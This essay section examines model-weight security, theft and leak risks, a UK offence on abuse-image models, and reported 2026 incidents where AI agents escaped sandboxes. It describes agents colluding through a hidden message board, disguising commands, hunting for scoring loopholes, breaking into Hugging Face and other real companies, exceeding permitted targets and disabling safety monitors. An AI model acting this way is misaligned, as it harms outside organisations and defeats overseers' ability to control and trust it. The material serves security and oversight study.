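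The offence may not yet be in force. On 25 August 2026, the official text of the Act still marked section 72 and its counterparts for Northern Ireland and Scotland as "prospective", meaning that ministers had not brought them into effect, though they may have done so since. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) describes the ban as existing law, but the official text is more reliable. Other offences in the Act took effect on 6 November. PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) covers those offences but doesn't mention image generators.

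The case for treating these weights as a wrong in themselves is strongest when they depict a real child. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), offenders adapt off-the-shelf models by training them on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that tracks such material, found a web page with links to models of 128 named victims. Training on those images exploits the victims again before the model produces anything. But section 72 doesn't require a real victim, and it would also cover a model adapted to generate abuse images without being trained on any, so it is partly a ban on a dangerous tool.

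The government says the offence will not criminalise AI developers. The wording supports this for a general image model, which can produce illegal pictures but was not made or adapted to do so. According to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* papers, several members of the House of Lords proposed an amendment that would have required providers to assess whether their services could generate abuse images. Section 72 does not include this requirement.

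A UK government paper on the bill acknowledged that the law blocked companies from testing whether a model could produce this material, or exposed them to serious legal risk if they tried. The Act lets ministers authorise such tests. This matters most for developers about to publish weights, because they cannot act on the results after release.

Criminal law has one advantage over a deletion order against a developer, because it applies to everyone in the country who holds an illegal model. A website that hosts one must remove it promptly after learning what it is, or risk committing the offence itself. The police still have to find the copies, many of which will be abroad.

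### Counting harms that are nearly certain

A simple model for the harms in this section is

*H* = *F* + *n* × *h*

where *F* is the harm that training has already done, *n* is the number of copies in circulation and *h* is the harm that each copy adds. Suppose *F* is $20 million, mostly unpaid licences, and each of 50,000 downloads adds $5. The total is $20.25 million, but publication accounts for only $250,000 of it. A developer deciding whether to publish should count the $250,000, because it can no longer avoid the rest. The $20 million belongs in the earlier decision about what to train on.

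A 1 in 1,000 chance that someone uses the weights to cause $20 billion of damage also gives an expected loss of $20 million. That damage is unlikely, but it would exceed what most developers could pay. If the probability were underestimated by a factor of ten, the expected loss would be $200 million. With copyright, the main uncertainty is whether the courts will rule the copying unlawful. If they do, a developer can buy licences or pay damages, and there is a limit to how much it would owe.

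Deleting copies would also probably do more to reduce the harm to songwriters than the risk of a catastrophic attack. If an order somehow led to the deletion of 99 per cent of the 50,000 copies, it would remove 99 per cent of the per-copy harm to songwriters. But 500 copies would remain, and an attacker needs only one, so the order might do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophic attack.

"Limited" here describes the total harm, and individual victims can still suffer severely. For a child whose likeness is in an abuse model, *h* is large for every copy, and no payment makes up for it. A criminal ban makes more sense for such models than licences and damages, even if the sums involved are small compared with those of a catastrophe.

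## Theft and leaks of weights before release

A thief can steal a model's weights, or a careless partner can leak them, before the developer has decided whether to publish them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) lists the theft of a powerful model by a foreign actor as one of three emergencies the US government should plan for. It recommends having protection in place before anyone develops such a model, because a government can do much less once the weights have been stolen.

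Theft of weights can matter even if the developer plans to publish them. How much it matters depends mainly on how long the weights are stored before release and whether the thief gets the same version that the public would have received.

### How weights get out

An outsider can break in over the network, typically by exploiting a software flaw or using an employee's stolen login. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, lists 38 methods of stealing weights, ranging from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-in. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods against real targets, including the password manager LastPass and the security firm Kaspersky. Strong protection against one method does little against the others, so a developer with excellent network security can still lose its weights to an employee who takes a bribe.

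Employees who already have access to the weights may steal them out of anger, for money or because they are being blackmailed, and a foreign intelligence service may get its own candidate hired. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but they disagreed about how many people should have access. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. If, for illustration, each person had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 3 per cent with 30 people and 26 per cent with 300. To ease the conflict over access, RAND proposes software that lets staff work with a model but makes its weights hard to copy.

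Cloud providers, outside testers and customers with early access may also hold copies of the weights, and a thief can target whichever is least careful. Criminals broke into Fireworks AI, a US company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, twice in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the second time they got in through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines, and reached datasets and "other AI-related data". According to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg, an investigation of the first breach found that the intruders had in some cases gained access to partially created AI models. Neither report says that they copied any weights. The breaches do show that several companies may have custody of a customer's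 unfinished model, because the company hosting it may rent machines from another provider.

Finally, a developer may send copies of the weights to selected researchers who agree to keep them private. Even if each group is unlikely to leak them, sharing with more groups means a higher chance that at least one does, as in the earlier example of 200 university groups.

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

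RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and perhaps two, citing press reports on Meta's LLaMA and on a model from Mistral.

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted a link to a copy on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then download it. In July 2023 Meta openly published a successor, Llama 2. If Meta would have published Llama 2 openly even without the leak, the leak gave the public a model of this kind about four and a half months early.

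In January 2024, an unfamiliar model appeared on Hugging Face, and users noticed it performed surprisingly well. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model and said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Mistral had already published other models, but not this one.

Both models leaked through people the developers had given access to, so the two leaks provide little evidence of how well developers can resist hackers. They show that a licence or a promise of confidentiality offers weak protection, and that nobody can recall a copy once it is circulating. The public learned of both leaks because someone posted the weights openly, whereas a spy agency that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks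 they knew of had never become public.

### Copying a model through its answers

Some reports of "stolen" models describe distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a large number of questions. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies have accused six AI companies based in China of running large campaigns to copy abilities this way from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

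A firm that distils Claude gets a different model that imitates some of what Claude can do, not Claude's weights, and it has to supply the base model and the computation itself. Anthropic can look for suspicious patterns of questions and close the accounts, which it couldn't do against someone running a stolen copy. Distillation also requires access to the model's answers, so an outsider can't easily distil a model that only the developer's staff can use. RAND includes distillation in its 38 methods because its study covers mimicry as well as copying, but the campaigns against Claude and the others did not involve weights leaving a developer.

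Distillation affects how much a theft of weights matters. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes xAI's safety policy, which describes distilling a model's written-out reasoning as a highly effective way to reproduce advanced capabilities quickly and with far less computation. If firms that distil closed models publish the resulting models, the public gets an equally capable model sooner, which shortens a thief's advantage.

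### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined a security level (SL) for each class. A developer at a given level should be able to stop attackers of the matching class and all weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what RAND asks for |
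|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Central storage, interfaces that make copying hard, a programme to detect insider threats, two independent layers of defence |
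| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | Storage cut off from all outside networks except for production use, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The experts also rated how feasible each theft method was for each class of attacker. They judged eight of the 38 methods feasible for states but infeasible for the three weaker classes, and a developer needs defences against those eight only from SL4 upwards. These defences are expensive. RAND says that at SL4 a developer can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, and may have to change how it sets up its data centres.

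A hardware limit on outgoing data would slow the theft of weights. At one gigabit a second, the smaller version of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes about three hours to copy. At one megabit a second, it would take 130 days, which gives the security team far more time to notice. A slow connection can still carry many of the model's answers, because text takes up little space. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

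Experts agreed strongly on SL1 and SL2, but less at each higher level. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The levels therefore record expert judgement about what ought to work, not measured rates of theft, and RAND calls them a rough tool.

In 2024 RAND stated that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that the SL5 Task Force has since been prototyping a standard that companies could adopt. It also says that security teams at the AI companies want better protection but are trying not to slow development.

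### How secure developers are now

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported security assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on RAND's scale. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which relays the report, says that companies at this level can probably withstand conventional attacks but not espionage by technically advanced states. Anthropic responded that defending against state-backed attackers would take more investment and cooperation with government. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection.

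The ratings come from two unnamed assessors, and outsiders can't check how they reached them. They are consistent with Lisa Thiergart's estimate in an undated talk, *Security*, that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. She stressed that no company states its level publicly. The agreement makes the ratings somewhat more credible, but both estimates are rough and may draw on the same conversations within a small field.

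Even if the ratings are right, the companies may be meeting the industry's own standards. Google DeepMind's policy, as METR quotes it, uses levels in line with RAND's and recommends only level 2 for a model that could give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. RAND's level 2 doesn't cover insiders, though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. DeepMind recommends level 4 for a model that could automate AI research, but adds that the whole field would have to adopt it.

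These assessments cover American companies that sell closed models. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes most of the known leading Chinese models as open-weight and "unprotected". Any weights that the public can download are unprotected, so this description is not evidence of how well Moonshot or Z.ai guards a model in the months before publication.

### What theft adds when release is planned

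Suppose thieves succeed at a constant rate of *r* per year. Rates for separate routes add up, so 0.02 for outside intrusion, 0.01 for insiders and 0.02 for partners and hosts make *r* = 0.05. All of these are invented. The chance that the weights are still safe after *t* years is e^(−*rt*), and the chance of a theft within *W* years is

1 − e^(−*rW*)

Here *W* is the time from when the weights first exist until the developer publishes them or an equally capable model becomes public, whichever comes first. After that, stealing the weights gives a thief nothing they couldn't download.

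A theft at time *t* gives the thief a head start of *W* − *t*. To find the average head start, counting no theft as zero, add up the chance at each moment before *W* that a thief already has the weights:

∫₀ᵂ (1 − e^(−*rt*)) d*t* = *W* − (1 − e^(−*rW*)) ÷ *r*

With *r* = 0.05, this gives:

| Time held (*W*) | Chance of theft | Average head start, counting no theft as zero | Average head start if a theft occurs |
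|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 0.16% | 14 minutes | 6 days |
| 6 months | 2.5% | 2 days | 3 months |
| 1 year | 4.9% | 9 days | 6 months |
| 2 years | 9.5% | 35 days | 1 year |

The third column grows much faster than the holding time. Keeping the weights twice as long roughly doubles the chance of a theft. It also doubles the average head start if a theft occurs, because the theft is about equally likely to happen at any point in the period. Together, these effects roughly quadruple the average in the third column. When *rW* is small, that average is close to *rW*²/2, so holding weights for two years instead of six months makes it about sixteen times as large.

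The two-day figure for six months is an average over all cases. In 97.5 per cent of them the thief gets nothing, and in the rest the head start averages three months. A developer preparing for a theft should plan for a head start of about three months.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was available as a hosted service for twelve days before Moonshot published the weights. The weights must have existed before the service launched, so the true *W* was longer. The same approach works for a closed model. If its developer uses it internally for three months and an open-weight model matches it four months after launch, *W* is seven months and the average head start is about three days. For cyber skills, where open models have recently lagged by six to seven months, the average head start would be about six days.

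Halving the theft rate roughly halves the average head start, and halving the holding time cuts it to about a quarter. But the formula counts only what theft adds to the effects of a planned release, so it doesn't mean that a developer should hurry to publish. Publishing on the first day reduces that addition to zero by giving the model to everyone, including would-be thieves. A developer that needs six months for testing is better off taking the time and securing the weights until release.

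### Where the calculation fails

Nobody knows *r*, the yearly rate of theft per developer. Suppose ten developers each go three years without a publicly known theft, for a total of 30 developer-years. If the true rate were 10 per cent a year and every theft became public, the chance of such a record would be e^(−3), or 5 per cent, so the record would be fair evidence that the rate is below 10 per cent. But if only one theft in four became public, the same record would be compatible with rates of up to 40 per cent. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, so a developer may not know that its own weights have been stolen.

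The rate is also unlikely to stay constant. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that incentives to steal weights grow as models become more powerful and costly. A model may also attract little interest until its developer announces what it can do. If the rate is 5 per cent in the first year and 10 per cent in the second, the average head start over two years rises from 35 days to 44. At 10 per cent throughout, it would be 68 days. A later increase adds less to the average because a thief who steals the weights in the second year has less time left to exploit the model.

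A more serious problem is that the formula measures only time, while a day of access is worth more to some people than to others. Most people who download a published model mean no harm, but someone who goes to the trouble of stealing one probably has a use for it. During the head start, software companies also can't use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. If the thief uses those weeks to get into a hospital's network, the access may last long after the model becomes public. A thief might instead post the weights online, as happened with LLaMA, giving everyone early access. In either case, an average of two days of early access could do much more harm than two days of access after publication.

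These problems mostly make theft look less serious than it is. However, a thief needs hardware and skill to run stolen weights, which rules out many amateurs for the largest models. It doesn't rule out the states and well-funded criminal groups that are most able to steal the weights.

### Versions that stay unpublished

The risk of theft ends on release day for the version that the developer publishes. RAND says there is no longer any value in securing specific copies of a model once it is public. But a developer usually stores other versions, which can still be stolen.

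Some unreleased models have weaker safeguards. METR uses the term "helpful-only" for a model trained to do what users ask without the usual protections against misuse. Developers have good reason to run such versions, because testers can't measure how well a model would perform a cyberattack if it refuses to attempt one. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* quotes OpenAI as saying that in July 2026 it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model internally, "all with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes".

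Stealing the helpful-only version of a model saves a thief the work of removing safeguards. This advantage shrinks once the developer releases the ordinary version's weights, because people who download them can remove the safeguards themselves, as CBS News describes. If the two versions differ only in how readily they refuse requests, a thief gains little by stealing the helpful-only one after the release.

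Theft of an unpublished version adds much more risk if that version is more capable than the published one. The developer may have removed dangerous knowledge from the published model, or stopped its training early, while keeping the stronger weights. Moonshot's reported comparison of K3.1 Pro with an unrestricted version suggests such a gap. If Moonshot kept the stronger weights, publishing the weaker ones did not reduce what a thief could gain by stealing the stronger ones.

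For a withheld version, *W* in the formula runs until somebody else publishes an equally capable model or the developer deletes every copy, whichever comes first. Suppose a developer publishes a restricted model after six months, and somebody else publishes a model as capable as the unrestricted version after two years. With *r* = 0.05, theft gives an average head start of two days for the restricted model and 35 days for the unrestricted one. If no equally capable model ever appears, the chance of theft reaches 39 per cent after ten years. Old checkpoints that are weaker than the published model are much less of a concern, because a thief could download something better.

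A planned release can also be cancelled. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that tests in the sixth month persuade the developer not to publish, and that an equal model would then take until the end of the second year to become public. The average head start, measured at the outset, is

0.8 × 2.3 + 0.2 × 35.3 ≈ 9 days

This is about four times the figure when release is certain, and nearly 80 per cent of it comes from the case where the developer decides the model is too dangerous to publish. That decision is useless if a thief already has the weights. The developer therefore can't justify weak security during testing by saying it will publish the model anyway, because it doesn't yet know whether it will.

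Company policies only partly reflect the need to protect model versions that won't be published. Meta's framework, as METR quotes it, makes security for moderate-risk models depend on the release strategy and limits access to high-risk models to a core research team. This works if Meta rates each stored version separately, but works badly if it uses the published version's rating to set security for an unrestricted version. Cohere, a Canadian developer, restricts internal access to unreleased weights more tightly than access to its other systems, and Amazon encrypts intermediate checkpoints. Developers of open-weight models have most reason to adopt these measures for versions they don't intend to publish, and they can reduce the risk further by keeping fewer such versions.

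## Harm caused by models during training, testing and internal use

A model can harm outsiders while its weights stay on the developer's machines, if it can reach other people's computers from there. Developers now train and test many models as agents, which run commands, read the results and continue for hours without anyone approving each step. The agents work in sandboxes, virtual computers that should have no connection to the outside world. In 2026 several developers disclosed that agents had broken out of a sandbox, or found an open connection in one, and entered the systems of organisations uninvolved in the test.

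### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest of these cases began in training, two months before the attack that made it public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to training runs in May and June for research models that the company did not plan to release. Some tasks needed files from the internet, but the sandboxes blocked internet access. The agents could still reach a shared server that supplied software packages, and on 12 May one of them left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found the note and left their own, and by 26 May agents had used a flaw in the server to get online. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in training had by then used somebody's exposed Hugging Face login to look for the missing file. The case fits the warning in METR's 2025 post that unintended behaviour might begin during training.

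The July attack began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working exploit. OpenAI ran the test without the filters it uses on its commercial models. Most of the activity came from an internal research model trained to be persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells with stronger safeguards, played a smaller part. Agents working on separate tasks set up a new message board on 8 July, regained internet access and found 14 Hugging Face logins in a public dataset. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine, and copied four private code repositories and some internal data.

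Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Developers such as Moonshot distribute their weights through the site, so an altered file could have reached everyone who downloaded it.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, and that about 700 joined the attack. These figures are approximate because the investigators used AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and because about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained commands that the agents under investigation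 had disguised. Some agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical in their written reasoning. But when a developer runs many copies of a model, it isn't enough for most of them to behave well. If one agent in a thousand starts an attack like this, a developer running 20,000 agents will have about 20 that do.

The agents gained nothing from the attack. According to METR, they had already worked out the answers to their tasks but expected the scoring program to reject any answer obtained by cheating, and they seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the program worked. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check. Many of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 that none of its models had ever solved, which made up 22 per cent of all 898 tasks. OpenAI's training had rewarded some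 earlier cheating of this kind, which may have made the model more likely to try it again.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. One of its teams noticed the message board and the internet access in late May. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the ExploitGym run, but OpenAI says they decided not to stop it. The company repaired the server after an outage on 4 July. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, before the people in charge of the response understood what the message board was for. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to act on several warnings. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents only on 20 July, a day after an alert about agents breaking into OpenAI's internal systems.

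The company then shut down the research model, moved its weights to restricted storage and rebuilt the affected systems. It now requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and uses tools in training or evaluation. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It based this on a replay of the incident, and a known incident is easier to detect than a new one.

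### Four break-ins by Claude models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found break-ins at three organisations. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported a fourth case on 10 September. All four happened in exercises built by an outside partner, which in the first three cases was the testing firm Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so Claude could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

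In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It collected login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's later assessment, it also deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used the stolen login details to get into that company's database.

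An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application, then stopped after identifying the target as real. That it stopped was partly luck, because the model continued in most of Anthropic's later reruns from the same point. In the fourth case, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

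In July, Anthropic called the first three cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, saying that Claude had mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. It has since retracted much of that assessment. In one experiment, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 partway through its transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but carried on much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of evidence in isolation were also much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards continuing the task.

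Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. The January case went undetected for about seven months. Even before that case was counted, the office of US Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's response suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic has since scanned about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found the same four cases but no others as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, although Claude did the reviewing. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

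Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, it has since resumed testing with tighter containment, more monitoring and new rules for outside testers. The article also reports that it moved 150 product engineers to security work. Anthropic also added a test modelled on the incidents, which can only be solved by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

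### Other incidents

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident while testing Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, and that it then took a series of unauthorised actions online. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, puts the number of AISI runs with such actions at 10 out of 122, or 8 per cent. (Despite the headline, the ten are test runs, not organisations.)

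Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500. This rate isn't comparable with AISI's, since many of Anthropic's runs may never have gone online and the unauthorised actions AISI counted can be much less serious than break-ins. The AISI figure is more useful for judging what happens when a model without cyber safeguards can reach the internet, but it is imprecise because it comes from only 122 runs. If those runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 4 and 14 per cent.

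Cross also lists Meta among the companies whose agents reached real organisations during tests, but this is a brief news summary and weaker evidence than a developer's own report. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) reports that some of Irregular's practice networks were connected to the real internet. A contractor that serves several developers can repeat the same mistake with all of their models.

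In October, India's cybersecurity agency said that models under test had entered Indian organisations' live systems and read confidential records. None of the organisations noticed until the AI companies told them, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026). The agency did not name the developers or the victims, so OpenAI or Anthropic may have already disclosed some of these break-ins. The same article reports that OpenAI apologised after one of its agents hacked an Australian government website.

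Agents can also misbehave in everyday internal work. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that agents switched off or weakened the tools meant to detect misconduct during two coding jobs at OpenAI in October.

### Would a check before release have prevented them?

| Case | Status of the model | Known damage | Who noticed | Could a check before public release have prevented it? |
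|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Mainly an internal model with no planned release | Commands run on 41 servers; private code and data copied | Hugging Face | No, because no release was due |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Not intended for general release | Break-in at one company | Anthropic, afterwards | No, for the same reason |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 | In tests of the kind Anthropic runs before release | Break-ins at several organisations; malicious package run on 15 systems | Anthropic, up to seven months later | No, because the harm happened during such checks |
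| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | In the hands of an outside tester | Unauthorised actions online | AISI | No, because testing was the source |
| OpenAI's coding agents, October | GPT-6 Astra, already on sale, and GPT-6.1 Sol | Internal monitoring disabled | OpenAI | Possibly, if the check had covered this kind of work |

These cases support METR's claim that a check tied to public launch can come too late. They also show that moving the same check earlier isn't enough, because for three of the Claude models the check itself put outsiders at risk. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried an exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world.

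Checking the sandboxes before testing would have helped Anthropic, which believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. OpenAI's sandbox had barriers, but the agents got past them using previously unknown flaws, so OpenAI also needed someone to watch the agents and stop the run. Developers can take both measures whether they plan to publish a model's weights, sell access to it or keep it to themselves.

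The harm so far has been modest. None of the companies has reported injuries or lasting damage to essential services. Claude broke in with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. A stronger model in an equally insecure sandbox could cause more harm, and most victims would probably not know until the developer told them.

### Misuse by insiders

An employee who has access to an unreleased model can use it to attack someone without the model escaping from its sandbox. Training the model to stay within its instructions doesn't prevent this, because the model may be doing exactly what the employee asks. The company has to restrict who can use the model, filter requests and keep logs that the employee can't alter.

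Such misuse is hard to recognise because staff who test cyber abilities ask for working attacks as part of their job, and a malicious colleague's request might look the same. Legitimate requests can also be mistaken for malicious ones. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion, commercial models refused to analyse the attack records because, it says, their safeguards can't distinguish someone responding to an attack from the attacker.

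Public evidence of insider misuse is much thinner than the evidence on agents. No employee directed the attack on Hugging Face or the break-ins by Claude. The clearest sign of an opportunity for such misuse comes from Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations between contractors and the company's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This shows that a company can leave insiders with fewer safeguards than its customers for almost a year, though not that anyone tried to get such help.

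Once a company publishes a model's weights, insiders and thieves no longer have an advantage over others in using that model. But anyone who relied on insider access can then run a private copy, where the company doesn't log their use.

### The gap between internal and public models

Some of the strongest models have no release date. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic has a model more capable than Mythos 5, and The Next Web adds that the company has no plans to release it. OpenAI's internal research model also had no release date, and the public learned about it because its agents attacked someone.

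The strongest argument for keeping this gap small is that if a company uses an internal model to build its successor, the first model's flaws may shape the second one's goals, and a check just before the second model's launch could come too late to correct them. AI Futures Notes therefore suggests that a company should release a model able to automate AI research to the public before using it for that purpose. The post also argues that giving access to only a few partners loses most of the benefit, because society learns much less about what the model can do.

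A serious downside of making a model public, and plausibly the biggest according to the same post, is that it helps competitors, who can use the model for their own AI research and train on its answers. This speeds up AI development generally and shrinks the leading developer's head start, which it might otherwise have used to be more careful. The post's guess is that the benefits are larger, but this isn't based on measurement.

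Outsiders can also find out what a model can do through a paid API, without open weights. A plan to release the weights shortens the period of secrecy only if it gets the model to the public sooner, and the need for caution may delay release instead. Suppose one developer opens its API after two months of internal use, while another tests its model for four months before publishing the weights because it can't take them back. The public waits twice as long for the open-weight model. If either developer keeps a stronger version for itself, the period of secrecy continues for that version.

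Having the weights makes outside researchers more independent of the developer. Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5 involved restarting the model from chosen points and examining its internal activity. Researchers with the weights and the transcripts could repeat that work without the developer's permission. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR depended on OpenAI for both access and records, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published report.

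### Does open release make loss of control worse?

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't reliably stop or correct it. Tse and colleagues leave this risk off the list in their framework for open-weight models, saying there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears. They still include loss of control among the unacceptable outcomes they adopt from a companion framework, so their claim is only about whether open release increases the risk.

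The 2026 record gives them some support. The best-documented incidents all involved closed models, and developers of closed models usually have the most capable systems. A swarm of 700 agents also needs a great deal of hardware, which few people who download a large model possess. Open weights can help defenders too. After the commercial models refused, Hugging Face ran its investigation on GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Neither the attack data nor the login details recorded in it left the company's own systems. (Z.ai helped write the framework, so it has an interest in the conclusion.)

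Most plans for keeping AI under control assume that whoever runs the model wants to control it. The operator is responsible for sandboxes, monitors and off switches. Once the weights are public, some operators will skip these precautions because they are careless, short of money or opposed to restrictions, and the developer cannot make them comply. Restraint by other developers doesn't solve the problem, since a careless operator needs only one sufficiently capable open-weight model. Governments could ban risky uses, but a ban would need to work in nearly every country and might have to be in place within months.

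OpenAI's own tests suggest how much the operator's precautions can matter. It built a test from the ExploitGym incident and found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT. Suppose a model is *k* times as likely to cause an incident without such precautions, and a fraction *f* of all runs lack them. Compared with a world in which every run has them, the number of incidents grows by a factor of

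1 + *f* × (*k* − 1)

With *k* = 100, incidents roughly double if 1 per cent of runs lack precautions, and increase about fiftyfold if half of them do. The value of *k* comes from one company's test of its own models, and nobody knows *f*, the share of runs without precautions, for any open-weight model. The formula also assumes that the number of runs is the same in both scenarios. Even so, a small share of runs without precautions could account for most of the incidents.

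The framework's list of accidents contains two reasons to expect openness to matter. Tse and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training, and that a flaw in one popular model, such as an ability to evade monitoring, can spread to many products. They treat these as accident risks, but both could also make it harder to keep an agent under control.

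In the Claude incidents, safety training alone did not stop the models from attacking real systems. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on its commercial Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Anyone running downloaded weights would have to set up such filters themselves.

The lack of evidence so far is a weak reason to leave out loss of control. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own transcripts, and India's agency learned of the break-ins in India from the AI companies. If a downloaded model caused similar incidents on a private server, no developer would have the transcripts, and the victims might not notice, as most in the 2026 record did not.

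The remaining disagreement is partly about timing. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to match the abilities of the July agents soon. It sells closed models and so has an interest in saying this, but open models have recently lagged six to seven months behind on cyber skills, which would put the date in early 2027. Optimists can reply that stronger models under proper control will by then help find flaws and repel attacks. That depends on whether defenders at places like the Indian firms get and use those models.

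Developers can learn more without waiting for an accident. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer could run an exercise like Anthropic's, isolated from the real internet, on three versions of the model: the bare weights, the weights with the usual precautions, and a copy after ordinary fine-tuning. If the bare and fine-tuned versions broke the rules far more often than the version with precautions, that would be the kind of evidence Tse and colleagues say is missing.

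## What outsiders could make of the weights

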